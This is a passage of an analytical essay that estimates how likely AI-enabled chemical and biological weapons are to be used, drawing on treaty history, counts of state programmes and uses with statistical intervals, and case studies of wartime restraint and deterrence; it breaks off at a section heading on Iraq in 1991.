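# The chance that catastrophic capabilities discovered by AI are used: evidence from chemical and biological weapons

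## From having a weapon to using it: what is being estimated

Chemical weapons kill or injure through the toxic properties of a chemical. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. States have built both on a large scale since the First World War, and some groups and individuals have tried to build them. These weapons have drawn new attention because artificial intelligence (AI) may put them within reach of more people or find new ones. Either development would make more catastrophes possible. Chemical and biological weapons offer unusually good evidence on how many would actually happen, because people have had these means of mass killing for about a century and have used them much less than they could have.

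The nerve agent tabun shows how wide the gap between having a weapon and using it can be. German chemists discovered it in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Germany made at least 12,000 tons of it during the Second World War, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*, but never used it in battle. Iraq made about 210 tons in the 1980s and did use it. *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* dates the first use of a nerve agent in war to February 1984, when Iraq released tabun at Majnoon Island during its war with Iran. The attack poisoned several thousand people and killed more than 300 within half an hour.

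The chemical was the same, so the difference must lie in the people who held it and their situation. For Germany, *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* suggests several possible explanations: Hitler's own injury by mustard gas in the First World War, early victories that made gas unnecessary, and later the fear that the Allies would retaliate in kind. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a government that holds back for fear of retaliation may well attack a victim who cannot retaliate, while a leader with a personal horror of gas may not.

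Biological programmes also differ in whether they led to use. Japan attacked Chinese cities with plague during the 1930s and 1940s, while the United States developed agents against people and crops and then gave up its programme in 1969. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) counts at least 12 countries that have had biological weapons programmes, and describes use over the past century as relatively infrequent compared with the capacity available.

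### What the weapons are, and what the treaties forbid

The law defines chemical weapons mostly by their purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical weapons treaty, counts any toxic chemical or ingredient for making one, unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. Chlorine held to disinfect water becomes a chemical weapon if it is put in a shell. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals also count. Biological weapons include organisms and toxins meant for use against people, livestock or crops, so toxins are covered by both definitions.

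The most important distinction among biological weapons here is whether the agent is contagious. Smallpox and plague can pass from person to person, while anthrax and botulinum toxin, like chemicals, in practice harm only the people the release itself reaches. The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States infected 22 people and killed five, and the outbreak spread no further. A contagious agent can go on to infect people the release never reached, and the attacker cannot control where the spread ends. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, points out that biological threats, unlike chemical ones, can amplify themselves, so even a small laboratory mistake could have very large consequences.

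The oldest of the three treaties covering these weapons, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, forbids only the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. States could go on developing and stockpiling them, and many did. The parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", which left a government free to use gas against a state outside the agreement, a colony or an insurgent group (Zanders, 2026, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). If one belligerent broke the promise, its victim could reply with the same weapons, and many governments stated this right in formal reservations when they joined. Most have since withdrawn those reservations, and most lawyers now regard the ban on use as binding on every state, member or not.

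The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they have, and not to help anyone else get them. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 member states. The Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons, and the convention's first article does not mention it, but a state that complies with the convention has none to use. The convention's weakness is that it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then vastly expanded its own biological programme in secret.

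The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, goes further. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, make military preparations to use them, or help others do any of these things, and they must destroy their existing weapons and weapons factories (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *CWC Treaty, Article I*). *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the convention's inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 99 per cent of the stockpiles that members had declared. It also notes recent uses of chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war and in assassinations, so a near-universal ban and the destruction of nearly all declared stockpiles did not end their use.

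All three treaties bind governments. They affect private groups and individuals only indirectly, mainly through the laws that member states must pass.

### The quantity to estimate

The expected number of uses in a year is the number of actors capable of it, times the share of them who try, times the share of attempts that succeed. States, organised groups and lone actors (one person or a very small group, acting without direction from anyone else) differ so much that each class needs its own product:

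**expected uses per year = Σ (N × a × s)**, summed over states, groups and lone actors

N is the number of actors with the capability, meaning the knowledge, materials and skill to make and deliver a weapon. The attempt rate, a, is the share of these actors who try in a given year. The last factor, s, is the share of attempts that end in use, which means a deliberate release against people, animals or crops. Building, testing and threatening do not count as use.

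To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose 20 groups are capable, one in a hundred of them tries each year, and one attempt in five succeeds. That gives 0.04 uses a year, or one every 25 years. Suppose 100,000 individuals are also capable, one in a million of them tries each year, and they succeed equally often. They add 0.02 uses a year. But if one in 100,000 of them tries each year, they add 0.2, five times as much as the groups. No survey could tell those two attempt rates apart. When many people are capable, the answer therefore depends heavily on an attempt rate that is very hard to measure.

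The expected number of uses also differs from the probability of at least one use. At 0.2 uses a year, two uses are expected in a decade, but the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent if attacks occur independently.

The formula also helps interpret history, because a period without attacks could mean that few actors were capable, that few were willing, or that most attempts failed. Wartime Germany had the weapon but did not try to use it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack with anthrax in 1993 and failed. The Rajneesh movement, a religious group in Oregon, succeeded in 1984, spreading salmonella in ten restaurants. Predicting what AI will change requires knowing which explanation is right, because better technical help does a lot to reduce failure but does not obviously affect willingness.

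How many people die is a separate question from whether a weapon is used. Walsh describes risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) also separates the two, using a model from insurance in which one variable counts the events, another gives the loss from each, and the total is the sum of the losses. If the size of losses is independent of how often they occur, the expected total is the expected number of events times the average loss. A single release of a contagious agent could account for most of that average, so expected deaths could be high even if few uses are expected.

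### Why the factors move together

The multiplication is exact because each share is defined as a share of the group before it. Problems arise when an analyst changes one factor and leaves the others unchanged.

Easier access may create intent. Someone with a grievance is unlikely to spend years acquiring a scientist's training to act on it, and in those years the grievance may fade, or a friend or the police may notice. If the work takes only weeks, some people who would never have started will try, so the attempt rate depends partly on how hard the task looks. But the people added by easier access may also be less committed and less skilled than those who could already do it, which would lower the average attempt rate and the success rate even as the total number of attacks rises. We can't easily tell in advance which effect is larger, and multiplying the old rates by a larger N ignores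 both.

Actors also influence each other. Under the original terms of the Geneva Protocol, a state attacked in violation of it was no longer bound by its own promise not to use the banned weapons, so the first use in a war made a second more likely. If attacks provoke or inspire other attacks, they will cluster, and the 86 per cent above would be wrong.

Probability and harm are also linked. Walsh considers an attacker who wants to contaminate a salad bar to keep people from voting. A more dangerous strain would be harder to get, so the attack would be less likely to succeed. It would make victims sicker, but severe or unusual illness would also draw a stronger public health response, which might reduce the total harm.

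The success rate depends on every stage from the idea to the release, because an attempt can fail at any of them. Walsh splits the process into five steps and multiplies their probabilities, using scores from an OpenAI study in which 50 people wrote plans with a chatbot and the internet and another 50 had only the internet. If a successful attack is assumed to kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 500 deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it, which means the chance of success rose from 0.5 to 1.7 per cent. An improvement of about 28 per cent at each of the five steps is enough to produce that increase, so small advantages deserve attention when they apply at every step.

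The absolute figures are much less reliable. Walsh reports that OpenAI's own analysis found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The scores graded written plans, and Walsh says explicitly that planning an attack and carrying it out are distinct abilities. The study's volunteers may not resemble people who would attempt an attack, and the chatbot is now several generations old. The calculation also starts from an attacker who has already decided to act, so it includes neither N nor a.

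### Wider access and new discoveries

AI could affect these numbers by widening access to existing weapons, through explaining what only specialists knew, or by discovering new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025, similarly distinguishes general-purpose chatbots, which may lower barriers for a wide range of users, from specialised biological design tools, which may extend what sophisticated actors can do. Some participants cautioned that it is difficult to say how much real-world help either kind of system gives, because biology still depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing.

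Wider access mainly increases N, mostly among groups and lone actors, since a government that wants an old weapon can usually hire the experts. Discovery matters first to those who are already capable. It may change their behaviour without changing N, if a new weapon lacks some drawback that had put people off the old ones. History is therefore a better guide to access than to discovery. If more people get hold of a familiar agent, we can compare them with past cases. The comparison is looser for an agent that nobody has ever had, and Carpenter and colleagues warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, which they call the Lucretius problem.

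The best-known example of discovery is an experiment published in March 2022. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines, to speak at a conference about how drug-discovery software could be misused. The team wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us." *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (Ekins) reports that the researchers set their own software to look for toxic molecules, and that it produced 40,000 candidates that met their threshold in less than six hours. The candidates included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that the software rated as more toxic than any publicly known agent. The researchers withheld the details of the method, and the journal's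 editor and reviewers removed more.

Nobody made or used any of the 40,000 molecules, and no laboratory tested their predicted toxicity. The list of structures also doesn't show whether a given molecule could be produced, stored or delivered. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* seems right to conclude that the experiment demonstrated how easily someone can redirect a drug-design system towards harm, not that these particular molecules are dangerous. Brackmann and colleagues, who work at or with Spiez Laboratory, note that chemists already know how to make the traditional agents, so an attacker would find those easier than developing something new. They add that a new agent would still be illegal, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose, whether or not they appear on its lists.

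In terms of the formula, the experiment lengthened the list of possible weapons but did not estimate how many people could turn a candidate into a weapon, or how many would want to. The only people known to have had the full list of candidates wrote a warning about it.

### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint means not using a weapon that one has or could have, for whatever reason. It keeps the attempt rate low among those who are capable, and explanations of it usually combine four causes. Deterrence is the fear of retaliation by the victim or its allies, as Germany may have feared in the later years of the war. A norm is a shared belief that using the weapon is wrong whatever the gain, and a very strong norm is a taboo. Doubt about military utility is the judgement that the weapon would serve its user's aims less well than alternatives such as ordinary explosives. Fear of losing control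 is the worry about blowback, which is harm to the user's own side when the wind turns or an infection spreads back across the lines.

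## How many states that built these weapons used them

Together, these causes have kept most states that built biological weapons from using them against another country. Chemical weapons have a worse record, though most of the known cases of use between states come from a single war. That record is hard to turn into a number because the result depends on what counts as a programme, what counts as use, and whether one counts states, pairs of enemies or years.

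### Biological programmes and the few that led to use

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, reports a peer-reviewed count of 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Eighteen of them probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had one or likely had one. The 23 include countries that only possibly had a programme, which helps explain why the figure is so much higher than the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's "at least 12".

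Far fewer programmes existed at any one time, ranging from none in 1920 to possibly eight in 1990. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, October 2025) instead puts the peak at ten, in the late 1970s. It cites a US government assessment from April 2025 that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today, and that Iran and China give cause for concern. Most programmes in history had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have been able to spread biological agents over large areas.

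Few uses of biological weapons are known. In *Biological Weapons*, the weapons historian Carus (2018) lists Germany's covert attacks in the First World War, Japan's attacks on China in the Second, some clandestine use against Germany in occupied Europe, and very little since 1945. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus 2017) describes the German operations as sabotage and as the first state-organised biological campaign. Japan's campaign was the largest, and almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, most of them civilians.

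A strict count includes only campaigns that a government organised against another country. Germany and Japan qualify, which makes 2 states out of 23, or 8.7 per cent.

A loose count includes any deliberate release by a state or its agents. Cross and Carus report that Rhodesia and South Africa used biological agents against guerrillas, and that Russia has poisoned its opponents. They add that biological assassinations have always used toxins, not infectious agents. Poland could be a fourth state, because it had a programme in the 1930s, possibly meant for use against an occupying army, and there were clandestine attacks on Germans in occupied Europe. That makes 6 out of 23, or 26 per cent. Some of these cases are debatable, and adding or removing one state changes the share by about four percentage points.

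With so few cases, the usual formula for a margin of error breaks down. For 2 out of 23, it gives a range that starts below zero. An exact interval instead consists of the underlying shares that could plausibly have produced the observed result. Its upper end is the share p at which there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding two users or fewer among 23 states:

**(1 − p)²³ + 23p(1 − p)²² + 253p²(1 − p)²¹ = 0.025**

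The terms on the left are the chances of finding no users, one user and two users. The solution, p = 0.28, is the upper end of the interval. The lower end is p = 0.011, where the chance of finding two or more users is 2.5 per cent. The strict share of 8.7 per cent therefore has a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 28 per cent. For the loose share of 26 per cent, the interval is 10 to 48 per cent.

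These intervals account only for chance. They are calculated as if the 23 states were independent and equally likely to use the weapon, which is a generous assumption, and they don't account for errors in the list.

### Counting years instead of states

The shares above give Rhodesia's programme, which lasted about four years, the same weight as the Soviet one, which lasted more than sixty. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) gives dates for biological programmes between 1946 and 2010, which make it possible to count years instead. The total is 339 programme-years in 11 states. It excludes China because the evidence did not settle whether China had a programme.

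Two-thirds of those years (228 of the 339) come from Egypt, Israel, North Korea and Russia, whose programmes the dataset treats as still active in 2010. That count may be too high, because Cross and Carus know of no reliable reports that Egypt's or Israel's programme continued into this century.

The estimate for the years before 1946 is rougher. A table from ATSU, an American university of health sciences, lists French programmes in 1922–28 and 1934–40, and programmes starting in Japan in 1932, Italy in 1934 and Canada in 1938. If the last three continued until 1945, these four countries account for 48 programme-years. Adding about 50 for Germany, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and the smaller programmes brings the pre-1946 figure to roughly 100 and the total for the whole period to about 439.

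On the strict count, two users in 439 programme-years is a rate of 0.46 per 100 programme-years. The exact interval uses the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. A count of two is compatible with an expected number between 0.24 and 7.2, which gives a rate between 0.06 and 1.6 per 100. The loose count of six gives 1.4 per 100, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.0. The figure of 100 programme-years for the early years is a guess, but raising it to 150 would lower the strict rate only to 0.41.

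These figures measure how often states with programmes used the weapons for the first time, not how often they attacked. They are slightly too low because the total includes the years after a state's first use, when it could no longer count as a new user.

Both strict cases fall before 1946, a period with less than a quarter of the programme-years. If the rate of use had been constant, the chance of both falling that early would be only about 5 per cent. This suggests that something changed after the Second World War, but two cases are too few to establish what. There was no strict use in the 339 programme-years after 1945, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 programme-years.

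### Chemical weapons: from wars between states to civil wars

The chemical record has more cases, but they are less independent than they look. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) presents a dataset on how states behaved in twentieth-century interstate wars. Each entry covers one state's conduct towards one enemy in one war, so Germany's treatment of France and France's treatment of Germany are separate entries. The dataset has 222 entries for chemical and biological weapons, covering 1900 to 1990.

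A later statistical test comparing norms with deterrence wrongly counted these as 222 cases of chemical use. Allison and Herzog (2019), in *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, rechecked the data and found that 173 of the pairs had no violations, 3 had minor violations, 17 lacked enough information, and only 29 had major violations.

Six of those 29 did not belong in a count of chemical attacks either. Three concerned exploding or expanding bullets, and two concerned biological weapons, which Bolivia tried to use against Paraguay in 1932 and Japan used against the Soviet Union in 1939. The sixth was a supposed German chemical attack on the Soviet Union in 1945, which did not happen, according to the dataset's own source.

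That leaves 23 pairs in four conflicts. Eighteen are from the First World War, three are from Italy's war in Ethiopia and Japan's war in China together, and two are from the war between Iran and Iraq.

Dividing 23 by 222 gives 10.4 per cent, or 11.2 per cent without the 17 pairs that lack information. A standard interval runs from about 7 to 15 per cent. This overstates how much more precise the estimate is than anything in the biological record, because the 18 pairs from the First World War were not 18 separate decisions. Once gas had become an ordinary weapon on the Western Front, a government that used it against one enemy was likely to use it against that enemy's allies too. Without that war, the numerator would be five rather than 23.

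Allison and Herzog therefore instead count each political actor's first verified, intentional use in each conflict from 1900 to 2019, leaving out lone attackers and attacks that nobody could attribute. Their table shows that use between states was already rare before the Chemical Weapons Convention, while use within states has remained common in this century. Most uses in the past eighty years have involved attacks on civilians.

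One of their sources was a list of attacks by Johnston, last updated in 2017. The better-documented wartime entries in that list show the same shift:

| Period | Users in wars between states | Users in civil wars, colonial wars and insurgencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1918 | Germany, France, Britain, Russia and the United States in the First World War | None listed |
| 1919–1945 | Italy in Ethiopia; Japan in China | Britain and the Red Army in Russia; Spain in Morocco; the Soviet Union in Xinjiang |
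| 1946–1990 | Iraq and Iran against each other | Egypt in Yemen; Iraq against its Kurdish population |
| 1991–2017 | None listed | Insurgents in Iraq; the Syrian government; Islamic State |

SGR's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* likewise attributes use since the convention to terrorist attacks, civil wars and occupations. A researcher who counted only wars between states would conclude that chemical weapons had almost disappeared after 1945, apart from one war, and would miss their use against civilians in Syria.

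Whether Nazi Germany counts as a user also depends on the definition of use. It did not use its nerve agents on the battlefield against enemies who could retaliate, so a count of military use puts it among the restrained states of the Second World War. But it murdered prisoners in gas chambers, 1.6 million of them according to Johnston.

Poor Toulabi finds that 18 states possessed chemical weapons at some point between 1946 and 2010. Three of them used chemical weapons in an organised campaign against people in another country during that period: Egypt in Yemen, and Iraq and Iran against each other. That is 17 per cent, with an interval from 4 to 41 per cent.

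A looser count adds Syria, for chemical attacks in its civil war, and Rhodesia and South Africa, for poisoning food and clothing meant for guerrillas. It also includes North Korea, for the recent nerve-agent poisoning of Kim Jong-nam, and Russia, for those of Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny. This brings the total to 8 out of 18 states, or 44 per cent. Poor Toulabi also describes American conduct in Vietnam as chemical weapons use. Counting it would bring the share to half, but the herbicides sprayed there were not designed to harm people.

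### The same history in different units

| What the count includes | Users | Out of | Share or rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, campaign against another country | 2 | 23 states | 8.7% | 1–28% |
| Biological, any release by a state | 6 | 23 states | 26% | 10–48% |
| Biological, campaign against another country | 2 | about 439 programme-years | 0.46 per 100 | 0.06–1.6 |
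| Biological, any release by a state | 6 | about 439 programme-years | 1.4 per 100 | 0.5–3.0 |
| Chemical, campaign against another country | 3 | 18 states, since 1946 | 17% | 4–41% |
| Chemical, any release by a state | 8 | 18 states, since 1946 | 44% | 22–69% |
| Chemical, interstate wars, 1900–1990 | 23 | 222 pairs | 10% | 7–15%, misleadingly narrow |

Counting assassinations and attacks on guerrillas as use raises the estimate about threefold. The strict rows are more relevant to a forecast of mass death, because a government that poisons a defector has not shown that it would attack a city. The loose rows are better evidence about whether governments will break the ban when they expect to get away with it, and the record on that is not very reassuring.

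On either definition, the share of states that used the weapons they built is higher for chemical than for biological weapons, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The periods also differ, since the biological count includes both world wars and the chemical count by state starts in 1946. Leaving out the years before 1946 would remove both cases of biological use that meet the strict definition and widen the gap.

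These rows don't show how heavily each user used the weapon. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019) found evidence for at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. A count of users includes that government once, while a rate based on attacks would mostly reflect its behaviour in the recent record. Counting users is better for estimating whether a state will use these weapons at all, though attacks matter more for estimating what happens after it first uses them.

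### Why the counts could be wrong

Secrecy makes the counts of both programmes and uses uncertain. According to Cross and Carus, only the United States and Egypt ever acknowledged a biological weapons capability while their programmes were active. Intelligence agencies have often misjudged other states' programmes. The Allies overestimated Germany's during the Second World War and seem to have had no idea how extensive Japan's was, and American intelligence later grossly underestimated the Soviet one. If another seven states had undiscovered programmes and never used the weapons, the strict share would fall from 8.7 to 6.7 per cent.

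Any hidden uses would raise the estimate. An assassin may choose a toxin because the death could pass for natural illness, and most of the covert cases now known came to light years afterwards. If three more of the 23 states had secretly used biological agents, the loose share would rise from 26 to 39 per cent. Hidden uses are less likely to affect the strict count, because a campaign that causes mass casualties is harder to hide.

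False accusations inflate the list of programmes. Using all 44 suspected countries as the denominator would give a strict share of 4.5 per cent, about half the real figure. Poor Toulabi compares the new dataset with an earlier one by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang, which listed 31 states as possessing chemical weapons and 11 as possessing biological weapons. The new one lists 18 and six. The periods differ slightly, and the earlier list included several states whose possession ended in 1945, but much of the gap comes from allegations that did not hold up. Writers had repeated vague official statements, often American ones, until they were accepted as fact.

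Official assessments could also change quickly. An American intelligence report covering early 2000 said Iran had several thousand tons of chemical weapons. The report for late 2003 said only that Iran "may have already stockpiled" them, and from 2004 the reports no longer mentioned a stockpile. Many lists included a Libyan biological programme that turned out never to have existed.

Claims of use need the same caution. Johnston's list attributes more than 6,500 deaths in Laos to chemical attacks between 1975 and 1983, an allegation that remains disputed. Carus (2015), in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, concludes that some reported biological attacks never took place and that reports of others rest on poor evidence. Even in Syria, where the war was closely watched, Schneider and Lütkefend dismissed 162 of the 498 reports they examined, according to EA WorldView, a news site that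 summarised their study.

Many states with these weapons may never have had a serious reason to use them. Each year that a state keeps a programme in peacetime adds to the denominator, although the state has no enemy to attack. Other states were at war but had better options. Counting all those years as evidence of restraint overstates how restrained a government would be when losing a war. A better denominator would include only the years in which a state had a working weapon and an enemy against whom it might help. Nobody has a reliable list of those years, partly because governments rarely record the attacks they considered and rejected.

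Many programmes also ended because the weapons fell short of expectations or governments preferred other options. Iraq closed its first biological programme in the 1970s for lack of progress. Its second programme filled only about 200 bombs and 25 warheads, around the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and these were poorly suited to spreading biological agents. Britain, Canada and France gave up biological weapons partly because of their budgets and other military priorities, and the United States decided that nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent.

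The table counts such cases as states that had a programme and did not use it. Many of them never had a weapon worth using, so in the formula for expected uses they are better evidence about capability than about willingness. Very few cases remain if the count is restricted to states that clearly had such a weapon. None of Poor Toulabi's six possessors is known to have mounted a biological campaign against another country after 1945, but zero out of six is compatible with a true share as high as 46 per cent.

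### What the past rate says about a new holder

If one more state starts a biological weapons programme and keeps it for ten years, the chance that it mounts a campaign against another country is 1 − e^(−0.0046 × 10), or about 4.5 per cent, at the strict rate. At the loose rate, the chance of any deliberate release is about 13 per cent. Together, the intervals around these two estimates run from about half a per cent to 26 per cent. This range is wide, but all of it implies that the state would probably not use the weapon in that time and that the risk is still large enough to take seriously.

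The calculation spreads the risk evenly over the ten years, but the chemical record suggests this is wrong. Poor Toulabi dates Egypt's possession of chemical weapons to 1963, Iraq's to 1983 and Iran's to 1987. In Johnston's list, each country started using the weapons in the year it acquired them. All three were already fighting at the time. Syria had chemical weapons from 1985, but the first attack Johnston attributes to its government came in 2013, two years into a civil war.

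Some of this pattern may come from how researchers date programmes, since an attack is often the first solid proof that a state has the weapon. Even so, a government that acquires a weapon during a war is probably far more likely to use it than the average holder, and one that acquires it in peacetime is probably less likely to. Whether a new holder is at war is therefore probably a better guide to the risk it poses than the average rate of use.

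The average also covers only states that had decided to build a weapon, usually in secret and at some expense. If AI and modern biology gave many governments the ability to make one without any such decision, applying the rate to all of them would greatly overstate the risk. Cross and Carus note that the number of programmes has not risen with the enormous advances in the life sciences, and they conclude that new capabilities are not leading states to decide to build weapons. This is good evidence about the technology of the past few decades, but weaker evidence about a tool that could shorten the work from years to months, because a government already at war could then start a programme and finish it in time to use the weapon.

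The rate is an even less reliable guide to how often states would use a new kind of weapon. Most of the programme-years in the denominator come from states not known to have had biological weapons that could cover a large area, and a more effective weapon could remove one of their reasons for not using it.

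## Deterrence: fear of retaliation

Scholars often cite fear of retaliation as the main immediate reason states have not used their chemical weapons, but Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that fear alone cannot explain this restraint. If fear is the reason, restraint depends as much on the victim's ability to retaliate as on the attacker.

Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, gives the basic rule. A threat deters if the cost of the punishment, multiplied by the probability that the victim will carry it out, exceeds what the attacker expects to gain. Since an attacker can release some of these weapons in secret, it helps to split that probability in two:

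**i × r × C > G**

Here i is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, r is the chance that the victim or its allies then retaliate, C is the attacker's loss if they do, and G is the attacker's expected gain. Suppose the gain is 10, the loss from retaliation is 100, and an identified attacker faces a 50% chance of retaliation. If identification is certain, the expected loss is 50, which is more than the gain. If the chance of identification is 10%, the expected loss falls to 5, so the attacker expects a net gain.

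All four values are the attacker's own estimates, so a false belief about the victim can deter as effectively as a true one. C includes only losses the attacker would not suffer anyway, so it may be close to zero for a ruler who expects to be dead or in prison within a month.

### Germany and Britain, 1939–1945

Britain and Germany promised each other at the start of the Second World War not to use gas first, but both prepared for a gas war. Germany had better weapons, including the nerve agent tabun. The Allies had large stocks of mustard gas but no nerve agents, and learned what tabun was only when they captured German stocks in 1945.

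German leaders did not know that the Allies had no nerve agents. In May 1943 Hitler asked Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, which made the nerve agent tabun, what chemical weapons the Allies had. According to participants' postwar accounts, Ambros replied that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, because the underlying chemistry had been published for decades. German chemists had also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on related compounds, and they assumed the research had become a military secret. Germany may therefore have refrained from using tabun partly because it feared retaliation with nerve agents.

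Other obstacles also mattered. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, notes that Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest agents when the war began, and that a growing shortage of raw materials later made gas a lower priority. But Legro also finds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

That fear was probably greatest in the summer of 1944. Gas might have badly hurt the Allied troops landing in Normandy, who were crowded onto a few beaches. General Hermann Ochsner, who had headed Germany's chemical troops, explained Germany's decision not to use it in a history written for the US Army after the war. He wrote that Allied air superiority had become so overwhelming that starting gas warfare "might have had incalculable consequences for our homeland." Allied bombers could reach almost any German city, and the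 German air force could do little in return. Ochsner mentioned moral and political considerations only in passing. His emphasis on bombers is more believable because a defeated general writing for the victors had good reason to stress those other considerations instead.

The same air superiority should have left Britain freer to use gas, and Churchill recognized this. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were falling on London, he asked the chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas, mainly mustard, would benefit Britain. He wanted to use it only if Britain's survival was at stake or if it would shorten the war by a year.

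The chiefs advised against using gas. Their planners thought it might help the Allies break through if the advance stalled in France or Italy, but did not expect it to decide the war. The chiefs, led by the Royal Air Force (RAF), also did not want gas to displace high explosive and incendiary bombs, which they considered proven. They were also concerned about retaliation, since Germany could still use gas against Allied troops and British cities, and they doubted that the British public would tolerate it as passively as people living under a dictatorship. Churchill was unconvinced but gave way, complaining about having to fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time."

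The side with less to fear from retaliation still worried about it, but much of its case against using gas was that its bombers were more useful carrying other weapons.

### Fear or military habit

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) offers a rival explanation for the restraint on both sides. Between the wars, governments singled out three kinds of warfare as illegitimate: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. In 1939 Britain and Germany wanted limits on all three. The limits on submarines collapsed within weeks and those on bombing within about a year, but the limit on gas survived. Both countries had reason to fear retaliation in kind for all three, so fear alone does not explain why only the limit on gas survived.

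Legro's answer is organisational culture, meaning the beliefs within an army, navy or air force about the right way to fight. Officers plan for a weapon that fits those beliefs and treat an accident involving it as an enemy provocation, but they neglect a weapon that doesn't fit and explain accidents away. German submarine crews had trained for aggressive attacks on trade, and one of their captains sank the passenger liner *Athenia* against orders on the day Britain declared war, killing 112 people. The RAF believed in strategic bombing, and Britain responded to an accidental German raid on London by bombing German cities.

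Gas had few supporters in the British or German army. British officers remembered it from the First World War as a nuisance that brought civilian chemists into military affairs. The German army relied on moving fast, and gas slowed advances and clogged supply lines.

Both sides accordingly passed up one pretext after another:

- In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed and injured several German soldiers. The German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using it for propaganda.
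- In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard wounds, so the army conceded that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb, and did nothing.
- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the contaminated air and water. The Allies censored the medical reports and prepared a statement admitting the accident in case the news got out.
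- At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told the German one that it was an accident, and the German commander took this on trust.

These incidents are good evidence that neither military wanted a gas war, but they don't help much to explain why. An officer who feared retaliation would have behaved the same way as one who thought gas was useless. To separate the two explanations, we need cases where only one applies.

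Countries have also held back from using chemical weapons when they faced little threat of retaliation, which deterrence does not explain well. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, because a British reply might have brought Japanese gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. The United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where Price and Tannenwald think it would have been enormously effective and Japan could not have replied in kind. They also list several later wars with no threat of retaliation, including Korea and the French war in Algeria.

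The culture explanation does not easily explain why Germany didn't use gas after 1943. The German army disliked gas because it slowed attacks, but by then Germany was defending and needed to slow its attackers. Legro argues that military beliefs often outlast the conditions that produced them because large organisations are hard to retrain. That is plausible, but it isn't the reason Ochsner gave. The explanation also fits poorly with Britain's plans for the summer of 1940. The British army disliked gas too, but it was ready to spray mustard on German troops if they landed on British beaches. Schmidt argues in *Preparing for Poison Warfare* that scholars have not fully acknowledged how close the Allies came to a full-scale chemical attack.

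The last months of the war are the hardest for a simple theory of deterrence to explain, because Hitler had almost nothing left to lose. The German military gave chemical stocks priority on scarce transport to keep them away from the fighting. After an accident at a depot contaminated the surrounding countryside in April 1945, the military proposed telling the Allies where the remaining stocks were. Hitler refused, but no chemical attack followed. The officers who would have had to carry out an attack could still expect to live in a defeated Germany and be held responsible for their actions.

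Both explanations are probably partly right. Fear of retaliation made gas unattractive to Germany when it most needed a new weapon, and military culture kept both sides from looking for an excuse to use it. The difference matters most for a forecast when the balance of power changes, because restraint based on fear can end as soon as the enemy can no longer retaliate. Restraint based on habit may last longer, but militaries would not yet have a habit of either using or avoiding a weapon newly discovered by AI.

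### Iraq in 1991

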